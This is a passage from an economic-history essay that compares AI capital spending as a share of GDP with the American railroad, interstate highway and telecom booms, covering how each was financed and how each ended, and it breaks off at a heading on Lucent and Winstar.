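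The investment firm Alhambra Partners also thinks the railroads were larger. It puts railroad investment at 2 to 3 percent of GDP on average and close to 6 percent between 1868 and 1873, compared with 2 to 2.5 percent for AI. Its railroad average is in line with Van Nieuwerburgh's, but it reaches the opposite conclusion because it uses current AI spending, while he uses a forecast through 2032.

The asset manager Vanguard measures how much each boom has raised investment since it began. On this measure, AI had added about 1.1 percentage points of GDP between its third and fourth years, generally a steeper climb than in the four earlier booms on Vanguard's chart. The measure excludes spending that predates the boom, such as most of the $97 billion the hyperscalers spent in 2020. It shows how fast a boom is growing, and a boom can grow faster than the railroads did while still being smaller.

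### Which comparisons put AI ahead?

The table compares AI with the American railroads on each basis. Except in the last row, the figures are percentages of GDP.

| Basis | AI | Railroads | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over each full period | 3.63 (forecast) | 2.24 | AI |
| Same, with Ulmer's data including locomotives | 3.63 (forecast) | about 2.1 | AI |
| Strongest five years | 3.6 to 4.3 (forecast, 2028–2032) | nearly 4 (1870–1874) | too close to call |
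| Highest year in the forecast | about 5 (2032) | above 4, perhaps 6 | unclear |
| Highest year so far | about 2.5 (2026) | above 4, perhaps 6 | railroads |
| Average for 2025–2026 | about 1.9 | 2.24 | railroads |
| AI without computing equipment | about 1.2 (forecast) | 2.24 | railroads |
| Share of all investment before depreciation | about 18 (forecast) | about 11 | AI |

Every row that puts AI clearly ahead uses the forecast, so that lead depends on companies spending roughly what Van Nieuwerburgh projects. If they do, AI will take a larger share of GDP per year over 2025–2032 than American railroads took over 1870–1890. The errors in the railroad data and the missing rolling stock are too small to change this result, but a shortfall in AI spending could easily change it.

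The claim is much weaker in the present tense. In August the financier Steven Rattner (2026) wrote that the "ongoing" buildout is "significantly larger" as a percentage of GDP than the major earlier construction booms in American history. That is not yet true of the railroads, since AI investment has at best only just passed their long-run average in 2026.

The journalist Derek Thompson (2025) made the more modest claim that AI is the largest buildout since the railroads. Actual spending already supports this claim well. Even if we exclude a third of the hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2026, the rest is about 1.7 percent of GDP, well above the 1.2 percent that telecom companies reached in 2000 and about level with the higher of Van Nieuwerburgh's two averages for highways.

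## How were American railroads financed, and how did their booms end?

At the end of the Civil War in 1865, the United States had just over 35,000 miles of railroad. By 1900 it had almost 195,000, according to *Railroad Receiverships and Modern Bankruptcy Theory* (Lubben, 2004), a legal study of how failed railroads reorganized. Companies built much of this track in two bursts. The first ended in the panic of 1873. The second peaked in 1887 and ended in a wave of insolvencies in 1893. Both times, many investors lost money, but the trains kept running.

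### Bonds, watered stock and federal land

A railroad had to spend heavily for years before it earned much, so its builders needed outside investors. Even in the 1880s, when many lines were long established, railroads raised about 90 percent of their funds by selling stocks and bonds, according to figures from Ulmer that Lubben cites.

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. Most railroad bonds were mortgages, which gave the lenders a claim on the track and other property if the company stopped paying interest. Bankers sold the bonds in New York, and their partners abroad sold them in London, Amsterdam and Frankfurt. British investors alone may at times have held a quarter of the railroads' stocks and bonds.

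Early in the nineteenth century, railroads relied mainly on stock, but by the end of the Civil War they got most of their capital from bonds. Lubben thinks the main reason was self-dealing by insiders. Shareholders had little protection if directors gave stock to their friends or awarded themselves lucrative contracts, while a mortgage bond at least gave its owner a fixed claim on property. Controlling shareholders also liked bonds because they could run a large railroad with little of their own money, and they often kept their position even if it failed.

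Much of the stock represented little or no cash. Companies gave it to bond buyers as a bonus or paid contractors with it at far below face value, a practice known as watering. In 1890, bonds made up about 51 percent of the railroads' combined long-term debt and stated share capital. Because so much of the stock was watered, however, lenders had probably supplied well over half of the actual money, which left little real equity to absorb losses before they reached the bondholders.

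The federal government helped mostly with land. It gave railroads about 130 million acres, in alternate square miles on both sides of their planned routes, which the companies could sell to settlers or pledge as security for bonds. But land in empty country brought in little cash during construction, so Congress added loans for the first railroads to the Pacific. The Union Pacific, which built west from Omaha, received 12 million acres and $27 million in government bonds, according to the Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*. It could sell the bonds at once but had to repay the government later.

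### How Crédit Mobilier paid its owners

The government loan covered only about half of what the Union Pacific needed, and private investors had little reason to supply the rest because the line crossed almost uninhabited country and was unlikely to pay a dividend for many years. Congress also required the company to sell its stocks and bonds for cash at face value, which few buyers would pay.

The company's leaders got around both problems with a construction company of their own. In 1864 Thomas Durant, who ran the Union Pacific, bought a Pennsylvania company with a very loose charter and renamed it Crédit Mobilier of America. Its directors and main shareholders were nearly the same people as the railroad's. The National Park Service's *The Construction Companies* describes how the money then moved, in simplified form:

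1. The Union Pacific signed a construction contract with a front man, at a price well above the expected cost.
2. The front man passed the contract to Crédit Mobilier.
3. The Union Pacific paid Crédit Mobilier by check, which counted as cash.
4. Crédit Mobilier used the money to buy the Union Pacific's stocks and bonds at par, as Congress required.
5. Crédit Mobilier sold those securities for whatever they would bring.

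Suppose a mile of track cost $50,000 to build and the contract price was $80,000. Crédit Mobilier would receive $80,000, use it to buy railroad stocks and bonds with a face value of $80,000, and sell them for perhaps $60,000. After paying for the work, it would keep $10,000. The railroad would have a mile of track that cost $50,000 and $80,000 of stocks and bonds outstanding.

These numbers are invented, but the prices in the largest contract were similar. On August 16, 1867, Oakes Ames, a congressman from Massachusetts, agreed to build 667 miles of railroad at $42,000 to $96,000 per mile. The total was $47 million, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' 1873 committee report, *Credit Mobilier Investigation*. Ames handed the contract to seven trustees, who were to divide the profits among Crédit Mobilier's shareholders.

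In January 1868 the shareholders received a dividend in Union Pacific bonds worth 80 percent of the face value of their shares, and in June they received another 60 percent in cash. The line did not meet the Central Pacific, which was building east from California, until May 1869.

The terms were so good that in one of the committee's cases, William Kelley, a congressman from Pennsylvania, made a profit without putting in any money. He had agreed to buy ten shares from Ames for $1,047 including interest, but hadn't paid for them. Ames sold the bonds from Kelley's first dividend for $776 and added the $600 in cash from the second. That covered the price of the shares and left $329, which Ames gave Kelley by check.

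Ames offered shares at par to some senators and representatives when shareholders thought the shares were worth at least twice as much. The committee concluded that he wanted friends in Congress who would resist any attack on the railroad's privileges.

Estimates of the total profit vary widely because the insiders took so much of it in securities that were hard to value. The Spatial History Project's *Railroaded* lists three calculations based on testimony to Congress. The profit comes to $42.8 million with the securities valued at par and $11.9 million with them at a discount. The third calculation gives more than $20 million, assuming that the government bonds and first-mortgage bonds paid for the whole line and counting most of the rest as profit. The National Park Service gives $16.5 million as the best estimate, on a line that cost about $63.5 million. Even that was a large profit for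 investors who never had more than $10 million in the venture at one time. American Heritage's *It Was Bad Last Time Too* mentions dividends totaling 805 percent in a single year, but a figure that high probably counts securities at face value.

The insiders had a partial defense. The House committee found that most capitalists had thought the project too risky and that the first contract, from 1864, had brought no considerable profit. When Crédit Mobilier issued new shares in the spring of 1867, it offered each buyer Union Pacific bonds of equal face value as a bonus, and some of its shareholders still declined. According to the National Park Service, almost all railroad historians agree that without such methods the line would have needed far more government aid. But the insiders took their profit during construction, and the railroad had to support its inflated capital for decades afterward.

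The Central Pacific's owners used almost the same arrangement. The railroad paid their construction company $54 million in stock, and one of the owners, Leland Stanford, later admitted that virtually all of it was profit, though this figure is also the stock's face value.

### The panic of 1873

By 1873, the country had about 70,000 miles of track, twice as much as in 1865. Many companies were still building and needed to keep selling bonds to finish their lines. Some needed new money just to pay interest on old debt.

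European funding shrank first. After the Vienna stock market crashed in May 1873, European investors who needed cash sold American railroad bonds or stopped buying new ones. American bankers had to raise more of the money at home.

The Northern Pacific was very vulnerable financially. It was building from Lake Superior toward the Pacific through country with very few settlers, and it had a huge land grant but no federal loan. Its banker, Jay Cooke, had become famous during the Civil War by selling hundreds of millions of dollars in government bonds to the public. He expected to sell the railroad's bonds the same way, but he couldn't find enough buyers. To keep construction going, his bank advanced the railroad money, including depositors' money.

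On September 18, 1873, Jay Cooke & Company closed its doors. Depositors at other banks rushed to withdraw their money. The banks called in their loans to stockbrokers, who had to sell shares to repay them, and prices fell so fast that the New York Stock Exchange shut for ten days.

Railroads that relied on selling new bonds now had no buyers. Lubben counts 89 that defaulted, and by another count about 115 had failed by September 1874. Companies built more than 7,000 miles of line in 1871 but fewer than 2,000 in 1875. Iron mills and locomotive works lost some of their best customers, and the depression lasted until the end of the decade.

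Lubben treats the railroad defaults as the cause of that depression, but economic historians still disagree about how much the defaults mattered compared with other causes. The crash in Vienna came before any of the defaults.

The Northern Pacific's bondholders had to exchange their bonds for preferred stock, which pays a dividend only when the company can afford one. The company resumed construction and finished its line in 1883, ten years after the panic.

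### Too many railroads

Investors returned within a few years. Companies added about 70,000 miles of track in the 1880s, including almost 13,000 in 1887, a single-year record. Late in the decade, more and more of the new track ran between places that already had a railroad, so it added capacity without reaching many new customers.

Railroads that served the same cities then competed for freight. Many of a railroad's costs, above all the interest on its bonds, are the same whether its trains are full or empty, so it gains from carrying any load that brings in more than the cost of the extra coal and wages. When several railroads cut rates to win such loads, rates can fall far below the level needed to pay interest.

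J. P. Morgan, a New York banker who had sold railroad securities to many European investors, tried with others to negotiate agreements on prices and territory, but the agreements soon broke down. In 1887, Congress banned pooling, a common arrangement in which competing railroads divided traffic or revenue among themselves. Meanwhile, the managers of two of the largest companies, the Baltimore & Ohio and the Santa Fe, used false accounts to hide the companies' losses for years.

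The Philadelphia & Reading failed on February 20, 1893, before the general panic began that spring. Investors were already worried that the government would run out of gold to redeem its dollars. The Erie followed in July, the Northern Pacific in August (its second failure in twenty years), the Union Pacific in October and the Santa Fe by the end of the year.

In December 1893, the business weekly Bradstreet's reported that railroads in receivership (court control of an insolvent company that keeps running) accounted for 24 percent of the country's railroad mileage and 20 percent of its railroad bonds. Their lines covered roughly 40,000 miles, more than the entire network of 1865. By June 1894, according to Lubben, 126 railroads with about a quarter of all railroad capital had collapsed. More than 500 banks failed in the same depression, and unemployment reached 17 to 19 percent by some estimates.

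The two crises hit railroads at different stages. In 1873, companies ran out of money while they were still building, and construction stopped abruptly. By 1893, construction had been well below its peak for several years, and large companies failed because their finished lines earned too little to service their debts. Lenders could therefore lose money even after a railroad was complete and carrying traffic.

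### What receivership did

An insolvent railroad was worth very little if broken up and sold, because nobody could move a roadbed or a tunnel. Judges also regarded railroads as public highways that had to stay open. The United States had no permanent bankruptcy law until 1898, and that law excluded railroads, so bankers, lawyers and judges worked out their own procedure.

A creditor without a mortgage, often one friendly to the railroad, asked a federal court to take control of the railroad's property. After the railroad admitted that it could not pay its debts, the court appointed a receiver, usually one of the railroad's own officers, sometimes together with an outsider. The receiver ran the trains and could cancel unfavorable leases and contracts.

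The receiver could also borrow money for repairs and new equipment, with the court's promise that the new lenders would be repaid before the existing bondholders. Even holders of "first mortgage" bonds might therefore no longer be first in line. Tufano (1997), in *Business Failure, Judicial Intervention, and Financial Innovation*, lists this kind of borrowing among the inventions that allowed insolvent railroads to raise funds.

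Meanwhile, bankers formed a committee for each class of bonds and stock. Investors handed their securities to the committees, which negotiated a reorganization plan. The court then held a foreclosure sale, and the committees bought the railroad for a new company. They could pay with the old bonds at face value, while an outside bidder had to pay cash, so outsiders seldom won. The debts stayed with the old company, which no longer owned anything.

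The bondholders received new securities in place of their old ones. To make another default less likely, reorganizers often used bonds whose interest started later or depended on the railroad's earnings. This lowered the company's required annual payments at the bondholders' expense. Creditors without a mortgage often got nothing, though courts protected some suppliers.

Shareholders could usually keep a stake by paying an assessment, a fixed sum per share. Lubben argues that this let them keep stock that should have gone to unpaid creditors. But his detailed examples date from 1915 to 1921, and an older study that Tufano cites found that shareholders who paid assessments would have done better to refuse, wait a month and buy the new stock in the market. That suggests they often paid more than their stake was worth.

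It is not clear how well receivership worked. Lubben followed the largest railroads of 1900, about half of which went through receivership between 1890 and the First World War. After the war, the railroads that had been through receivership were more than two and a half times as likely to fail as the others. He concludes that the procedure left them with too much debt. Tufano, by contrast, argues that the new kinds of securities made later defaults less likely. Both could be right, because reorganized railroads may have been safer than they would have been with their old debts but still weaker than companies that had never failed. Some also had poor routes, which no change in their finances could fix.

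Receivership also let bankers combine railroads into larger systems. Contemporaries called Morgan's method "Morganization." He cut a railroad's fixed payments, then put its shares into a voting trust, in which a few trustees voted on behalf of all the shareholders for several years. He used this control to discourage rate wars with neighboring lines. Between 1894 and 1896 he became a trustee of the Southern, the Erie, the Northern Pacific and the Reading. He gave up on the Union Pacific, but another banker, Jacob Schiff, reorganized it successfully, according to Financial History (2021).

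By 1906, seven groups controlled about two thirds of the country's track and took in 85 percent of the industry's earnings. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a railroad-style crash could let dominant AI firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Lubben found that Morgan's involvement did little to keep a railroad out of trouble later, which suggests that this kind of consolidation may not make the surviving companies safer.

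### What the country gained

Railroads could fail as investments and still make the country richer, because much of their benefit went to people who didn't own railroad stocks or bonds. Economists have tried to measure that benefit by estimating how the economy of 1890 would have differed without railroads.

Robert Fogel made the best-known early estimate of the railroads' economic benefit in 1964. He calculated how much more it would have cost to move goods, chiefly farm products, by river, canal and wagon, a difference economists call the "social savings" of the railroads. He also counted the lost value of farmland that would have been too far from water to be worth farming. His total was 2.7 percent of national output, less than a typical year's growth at the time, so on this estimate the railroads were useful but not essential.

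In *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, Donaldson and Hornbeck looked at land prices instead. If a new railroad makes it cheaper to ship grain, nearby farmland becomes more valuable. They worked out the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties, by rail and water, and used the results to measure each county's "market access", meaning how cheaply it could trade with the rest of the country. Between 1870 and 1890, a 1 percent rise in market access raised the value of a county's farmland by about 1.1 percent.

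Donaldson and Hornbeck estimated in their working paper that removing all railroads in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 64 percent. They lowered this to 60 percent in the journal version of *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, published in 2016. The equivalent annual loss was 3.2 percent of national output, only a little more than Fogel's estimate, because land yields only a small part of its price each year. They also tested Fogel's suggestion that the country could have dug more canals. In the working paper, they estimated that new canals would have made up for only 13 percent of the loss, and better country roads for 20 percent.

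Both methods assume that the rest of the economy was working efficiently. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, dropped that assumption and got a much larger estimate. Using census data on manufacturing, they found that producers' costs averaged only about 80 percent of revenue. They take this as a sign that factories were producing too little, perhaps because they could not borrow enough or because they kept prices high. An extra $80 of labor, materials and equipment would then have produced about $100 worth of goods. Anything that led factories to expand, such as a railroad that brought them new customers, made the country richer by the difference.

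Counties that gained better market access expanded. From 1860 to 1880, an increase in market access of one standard deviation, a measure of how much counties typically differed, raised a county's productivity by 20 percent. Factories in these counties mostly used more inputs and didn't become noticeably better at turning them into goods.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg needed a model of trade and migration to extend their county results to the whole country. They estimate that without railroads, national productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5 percent lower if the population had stayed the same. They add this to Fogel's 2.7 percent, which covers the direct saving on transport, for a total about three times his. If the population had instead been smaller because immigrants had less reason to come, they estimate that productivity would have been 27 percent lower.

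The 27 percent figure describes how much smaller the whole economy would have been, with fewer people in it. It does not mean that the average American would have been 27 percent poorer. The fixed-population estimate is a better guide to what the railroads did for a country of a given size. Both estimates depend on the gap between the factories' revenue and their costs. If the census missed some of those costs, the gap and the gain were both smaller than estimated.

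### Who received the return

Hornbeck and Rotemberg also estimate a return to society of 48 percent a year on the $8 billion invested in railroads in 1890, of which the railroads captured only 7 percent. The rest went to others, such as farmers, manufacturers and their customers.

Seven percent of 48 percent is about 3.4 percent a year, which had to cover the bondholders' interest and the shareholders' profit. Ten-year U.S. government bonds paid at most just under 4 percent in the 1890s. As a group, railroad investors therefore earned about as much as government bondholders, with far more risk. If the $8 billion is too high, as the railroads' book values often were, the true return was somewhat higher.

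The 48 percent return appears to depend on the larger estimate, in which the population changes. That estimate amounts to about $3.8 billion a year, or roughly a quarter of GDP in 1890. With the population fixed, the total gain of 8.2 percent would be closer to $1.2 billion, a return of about 15 percent a year. That is still several times what investors received.

Individual investors' returns also varied widely around the average. Crédit Mobilier's owners got back more than the face value of their shares within months, while the Northern Pacific's early lenders had to exchange their bonds for preferred stock. The timing and terms of an investment could affect returns more than whether the railroad proved useful.

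A high return on the whole network also does not mean every mile was worth building. The first railroad into a county might transform it, but a second line beside the first added much less. The companies that built parallel track in the late 1880s helped cause the rate wars that ruined them, and the country probably gained far less from their track than the 48 percent average suggests.

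## How were the interstate highways financed, and why did no crash follow?

Drivers paid for most of the interstate highway system through federal taxes on fuel, tires and trucks, whereas American railroads relied on private lenders. President Dwight Eisenhower first wanted the government to borrow most of the money, but the House of Representatives rejected his plan by 28 votes in 1955.

### The bond plan

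Eisenhower asked Lucius Clay, a retired general, to work out how to pay for a national network of about 40,000 miles. Clay's committee proposed a Federal Highway Corporation that would sell about $20 billion of bonds and spend the money within ten years. Federal fuel taxes would repay the bonds by 1987, so Congress would not have to raise any tax.

Clay's bill also stated that the United States did not guarantee the bonds, so they would not count toward the public debt or its legal limit. But the Comptroller General, who audits the government for Congress, thought it "highly improbable" that Congress would let the bonds default, according to *Federal Highway Policy Under President Eisenhower, 1955-1956*, a history by the Eno Center for Transportation, a think tank.

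Harry Byrd, the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, led the opposition. He objected that interest would cost $11.5 billion, more than half the amount borrowed. He also warned that the corporation would spend all the money in the first ten years, and that the fuel tax would then go to bondholders for another 22 years while the country still needed new roads. "Nor can we evade debt by definition," he told the Senate, which rejected the plan by 60 votes to 31.

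The House also voted down a Democratic bill that would have paid for the roads with higher taxes. Its first version would have raised the gasoline tax from 2 to 3 cents a gallon but tripled the diesel tax to 6 cents. Trucking, oil and rubber companies lobbied hard against it. According to the Federal Highway Administration, highway users asked why they should pay for a network that would benefit everyone.

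In 1956, Congress found taxes that the truckers would accept. It set both fuel taxes at 3 cents a gallon and reduced the proposed taxes on heavy tires. It also put the money into a new Highway Trust Fund to assure drivers that their taxes would pay for roads. The bill raised about as much as the one that had failed, yet it passed the House by 388 votes to 19. Eisenhower signed it as the Federal-Aid Highway Act on June 29. The act provided $24.8 billion for the interstates over thirteen years, equal to 5.6 percent of one year's GDP.

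### How pay-as-you-go worked

Each year, the federal government divided the interstate money among the states, and from 1960 each state's share depended on how much it would cost to finish its routes. The states hired contractors, paid them and claimed back 90 percent of the cost from the trust fund.

Byrd added a rule to stop the fund from overspending. If the Treasury expected the fund to run out of cash by the end of the coming fiscal year, the government had to cut every state's interstate allotment by the same proportion. It could restore the money later if tax receipts improved. Officials expected this "Byrd Test" to push about $3.8 billion of spending from the 1960s into the 1970s.

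The fund got into difficulty almost immediately. A recession in late 1957 reduced tax receipts, and in January 1958 the estimated cost of the system rose. Congress suspended the Byrd Test for two years and increased spending to fight the recession, but did not raise taxes. By the summer of 1959, the fund was nearly out of cash. Federal officials told the states to prepare for a halt to new contracts and said they might have to leave about $500 million of the states' claims unpaid for months.

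Congress then raised the fuel tax to 4 cents. The Treasury advanced the fund $359 million, which the fund repaid with interest by the following June, according to the Eno Center's *Federal Highway Policy Under President Eisenhower, 1957-1961*. The government also postponed $200 million of interstate money and limited how quickly states could sign new contracts.

The federal highway program had no private lenders. When its money ran short, states and contractors had to wait, and drivers paid a penny more per gallon. A similar shortage at the Northern Pacific had brought down the railroad's bank and set off the panic of 1873.

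The roads also did not have to make money. Eisenhower justified them by citing deaths on bad roads, the cost of those roads to drivers, future congestion and the need to evacuate cities in a nuclear attack. The fund received taxes on driving anywhere in the country, so an empty stretch of interstate in Montana did not cause a default. If Americans had driven less overall, receipts would have fallen and construction would have slowed.

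### Five times the original estimate

In 1955 and 1956, Congress debated a network that it expected to cost about $27 billion. By 1991, the estimate was almost five times as high. The table gives selected estimates from the Federal Highway Administration's *Part III* and the amounts the states had already committed. The 1955 figure comes from the agency's *The Golden Fleece*, which explains why that estimate was so wrong.

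| Year of estimate | Total cost, $ billion | Already committed, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 27.2 | – |
| 1958 | 37.6 | 5.5 |
| 1968 | 56.5 | 28.1 |
| 1975 | 89.2 | 52.9 |
| 1985 | 120.5 | 90.2 |
| 1991 | 128.9 | 111.4 |

The first cost estimate left out a lot. Federal engineers had priced only the 37,700 miles on the 1947 map, at 1954 prices, and assumed that in the countryside states would mostly widen existing roads. Clay added $4 billion for more urban routes but said this would not cover the full need.

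Officials later broke down about $79 billion of the increase by cause. Higher prices for the same work accounted for 52 percent, the cost of land for 10 percent, and changes to the design of the roadway for 8 percent. Overruns on construction contracts accounted for only 3 percent. The causes other than higher prices added about $38 billion, more than the whole system was supposed to cost, although part of that also reflects the higher prices of later years.

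When the interstates cost almost five times their estimate, Congress could raise taxes and give the states more time. A private company in that position would probably have gone bankrupt unless its revenue rose too. The plan was to finish in 13 years, but the last section of Interstate 70 in Colorado opened only in October 1992, and Interstate 105 in Los Angeles followed in 1993, according to Jalopnik's *How Long Did It Take The U.S. To Build The Interstate Highway System?* Most of the network was open by 1973, but the remaining links were often in cities, where construction was expensive. At the end of 1989, Massachusetts still had $3.9 billion of work to do, all of it on two routes that meet in Boston.

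The delays made the end of the boom gentler by giving builders two decades to adjust. According to the table, states committed roughly $3 billion to $4 billion a year from 1968 through 1991. Prices nearly quadrupled over that period, so the same dollars bought less and less construction. As the economy grew more than sixfold in nominal dollars, interstate spending shrank from nearly 0.4 percent of GDP to about 0.05 percent.

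### Who paid in other ways

The highways also did harm that didn't appear in the budget, much of it to people who lived in their path. Freeway construction displaced about one million people in the two decades after the 1956 act, according to Wikipedia's *Interstate Highway System*. In dense cities, the routes destroyed many established neighborhoods, often on purpose, as part of "urban renewal." Residents fought back in the freeway revolts, and governments abandoned or moved several planned routes.

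Urban routes had helped win votes for the program. In September 1955, federal officials chose the last 2,319 miles of routes, in and around cities, and Congress received detailed maps of them before it voted the next year. According to an aide's notes from April 1960, Eisenhower said that running interstates through congested parts of cities was entirely against his wishes. Another official at that meeting remembered a milder reaction, and Eisenhower left the routes on the maps.

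The trust fund ran short of money again long after the boom. Congress last raised the federal gasoline tax in 1993, and since then cars have become more efficient and construction more expensive. In 2005, Congress loosened the Byrd Test so much that the fund could run out of cash before the test took effect, and in 2008 it did run out. Congress has repeatedly topped up the fund with general tax revenue ever since.

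By law, the fund cannot have a negative balance (Congressional Budget Office [CBO], 2026). CBO therefore calculates the shortfall the fund would have if the government paid every bill. In June 2026, it put the total shortfall by the end of 2031 at about $131 billion. A third of that is for public transit, which the fund now also supports. A House bill would raise the total to about $148 billion (Roll Call, 2026). In September, Congress extended the current programs only until December 11 (Obando, 2026).

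These shortfalls show that pay-as-you-go works only as long as Congress keeps taxes and spending balanced. General taxpayers cover the losses, so they now pay for roads whether or not they drive.

### What the roads added to productivity

American productivity grew quickly in the 1950s and 1960s, when governments were building many roads, and grew more slowly after 1973, when they were building far fewer. The roads may have raised productivity, but fast growth may also have let the country afford more roads.

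In *Roads to Prosperity?* (1999), the economist John Fernald tested these explanations by comparing industries that used many cars and trucks with industries that used few. If roads raised productivity, the first group should have gained more from the building boom and lost more when it ended. If growth paid for the roads but the roads did little for growth, there would be no reason to expect that pattern.

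The working-paper version, Fernald's *Roads to Prosperity?* (1997), covers 29 industries from 1953 through 1989, leaving out farming and mining. Fernald had no direct measure of how much each industry used roads. Instead, he used its vehicle share, the part of the value it produced that went to the cost of its vehicles, which averaged 1.6 percent. In simplified form, he estimated:

difference from average productivity growth = 22 × (industry's vehicle share − average vehicle share) × growth in roads

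The road network grew by about 4 percent a year before 1973. For an industry with a vehicle share of 3.6 percent, two points above average, the formula gives productivity growth about 1.8 percentage points a year faster than average. After 1973, roads grew by only 1 percent a year, and the formula gives an advantage of only about 0.4 points. The data fit this pattern, even when Fernald grouped the industries in different ways.

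For the whole economy, he multiplied 22 by the average vehicle share and by the growth in roads. Roads contributed about 1.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth before 1973 and about 0.4 points afterward. That one-point drop accounts for most of the 1.3-point slowdown in productivity growth.

Taken literally, the same estimate implies that every extra dollar of roads added more than $1.30 to GDP each year. The country would need ten times as many roads for the return to fall to a more normal level. Fernald thought this implausible and concluded that the high return came from building the first network. A second interstate beside an existing one saves little time unless the first is full. The road-building of the 1950s and 1960s therefore raised the level of productivity once and could not keep raising it at the same rate.

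The evidence that the first network was productive is much stronger than the evidence that a second would not be. Fernald could rule out that roads were unproductive before 1973. Road growth hardly varied after that, so his estimates for later years are too imprecise to distinguish a return of zero from a normal return. Cost-benefit studies that he cites put the return on new urban highways at 10 to 20 percent a year, which is well short of 130 percent but still worthwhile. His data cover all roads, so he inferred the role of the interstates from the timing of their construction.

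### Would private builders have avoided a crash?

Some toll road builders did borrow from private investors in the same years, and not all could repay. The Chicago Skyway, a toll road and bridge that opened in 1958, attracted less traffic than its backers expected. Its lenders depended on the tolls from that one road, and it defaulted on its bonds in 1963.

Clay's bonds would have been much safer because they would have relied on fuel taxes from the whole country and, in practice, on the federal government. Even if Congress had approved them, a crash like that of 1873 would have been unlikely. The program was safe for investors mostly because the government backed it, and private builders would not have had that backing.

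Rising demand also helped. Americans drove more almost every year, including after 1973, and Fernald found signs that congestion was a problem by that year. The country never had a long national glut of highways, so we can't tell from their history how well pay-as-you-go financing would have worked during one.

The interstate highways show that a country can avoid a financial crisis while spending about as large a share of GDP as the United States later spent on telecom, if taxes pay for the work and the builders can slow down. A company that pays for construction only from its own cash flow comes closest to this arrangement. But its shareholders may push it to stop within months if its projects disappoint, whereas the states kept building interstates for 36 years.

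## How was the telecom boom financed, and how did it end?

The telecom companies that built networks from 1996 through 2003 depended on private lenders and shareholders. Unlike the highway builders, they could not raise a tax when revenue fell short. More than twenty carriers went bankrupt, even though internet traffic roughly doubled every year.

### What started the boom

Until 1996, most American households could buy local telephone service from only one company, usually one of the regional "Baby Bells" that AT&T had spun off in 1984. Long-distance service was already competitive, and the *Telecommunications Act of 1996* opened local service to competition too. It required the Bells and other established local companies to let rivals use their networks at regulated rates. In return, the Bells could offer long-distance and cable service, according to the Mackinac Center's *Telecom Act of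 1996*.

Hundreds of new local carriers started up, and other new companies built long-distance networks. Some critics later blamed the act for the excesses that followed. *Beyond the Turmoil*, an article by Charles Gerena for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, reports two versions of this argument. Robert Atkinson and Eli Noam of Columbia University thought national rules had reassured investors and released "a torrent of inexpensive capital." Solveig Singleton, an analyst at a free-market think tank, thought regulators had led investors to expect protection for weak newcomers.

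The act probably explains only part of the boom. Its rules were less reassuring than Atkinson and Noam suggest, since Brookings' *Are We Deregulating Telephone Services* warned early on that disputes over them could stay in the courts for years. In addition, most of the overbuilding was in long-distance networks, where competition began before the act. Reed Hundt, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) when Congress passed the act, still defends the policies of that period. In AEI's *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (2026), he credits the FCC's auctions of radio spectrum with launching the digital cellular industry.

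### Did internet traffic double every 100 days?

Investors also had an estimate of internet traffic growth that seemed to justify almost any amount of construction. In 1997, Michael O'Dell, the chief scientist of the internet carrier UUNet, estimated that traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would be more than a twelvefold increase every year. *The Emerging Digital Economy*, a 1998 report for the Commerce Department by Margherio, Henry and colleagues, stated this as fact in its introduction and credited it to UUNet a few pages later.

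UUNet belonged to WorldCom, a long-distance company that stood to gain from the growth of the internet. In a 2002 Wall Street Journal article, *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, Yochi Dreazen found that the government reports repeating the claim had no source for it other than WorldCom. People familiar with UUNet told him that the company had routinely counted the capacity of its lines as traffic. WorldCom officials said they had meant capacity all along and had not tried to mislead anyone.

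In *Internet growth*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko used simple arithmetic to show that the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months could not be true for long. Traffic growing at that rate increases 16-fold in a year and almost 17 million-fold in six years. The main American internet network carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. If its traffic had grown that fast until the end of 2000, then even with Odlyzko's generous estimate of 500 million internet users worldwide, each user would have been using about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most people had modems with a maximum speed of 28,000 bits per second, and they were typically online for less than an hour a day.

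Capacity could not have grown that fast either. Odlyzko calculated that the country would have needed more than 600,000 coast-to-coast links of the large kind then in use, far more than all the existing fiber could carry.

The claim had some basis. Traffic grew about tenfold a year in 1995 and 1996, when web browsers and flat-rate pricing brought the public online. Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman found that growth then slowed to about 100 percent a year. Their evidence was partial because most carriers kept their traffic figures secret, but later estimates by other analysts were also far below the popular claim. According to slides from the University of Minnesota, where Odlyzko later worked, the American backbone, the internet's main long-distance links, carried 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes a month at the end of 2000, at most about 2,100 times as much as in 1994.

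Better information was available well before the heaviest spending, since Coffman and Odlyzko published their first estimate in October 1998. Two years later, James Crowe, the head of the fiber company Level 3, was still telling financial analysts that traffic doubled every three or four months. Hundt wrote in a book published in 2000 that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. In 2002, he told Dreazen that there had been "just no way" for traffic to justify all the new networks.

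### Bonds, bank loans and shares

New carriers had to build much of their networks before they could serve many customers, so they needed outside money for years. Few had the profits or credit history to borrow cheaply. Many sold high-yield bonds, or junk bonds, which pay more interest because the borrower is more likely to default. They also issued shares and took out bank loans.

Winstar, which sold local and long-distance service to businesses, raised money in all of these ways. By May 2000, it had raised almost $1 billion from shareholders and $1.6 billion from public debt, and a group of banks had agreed to lend it another $1.15 billion. If Winstar borrowed the full amount, nearly three quarters of the total would be debt. Its main equipment supplier was also lending to it.

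The banks that sold telecom securities also employed analysts who recommended them. After Level 3 sold shares to the public in 1998, Jack Grubman, an analyst at Salomon Smith Barney, wrote that "no matter how much bandwidth is available, it will get used." In 2003, regulators fined him $15 million and barred him from the securities industry for publishing misleading research.

By the time of the crash, telecom companies owed about $1 trillion, according to the World Bank's *Boom, bang, bust in technology investments* (2026). Like the railroads, many had to make fixed payments on assets whose revenue was still uncertain.

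### How Lucent lent Winstar the money to buy its equipment

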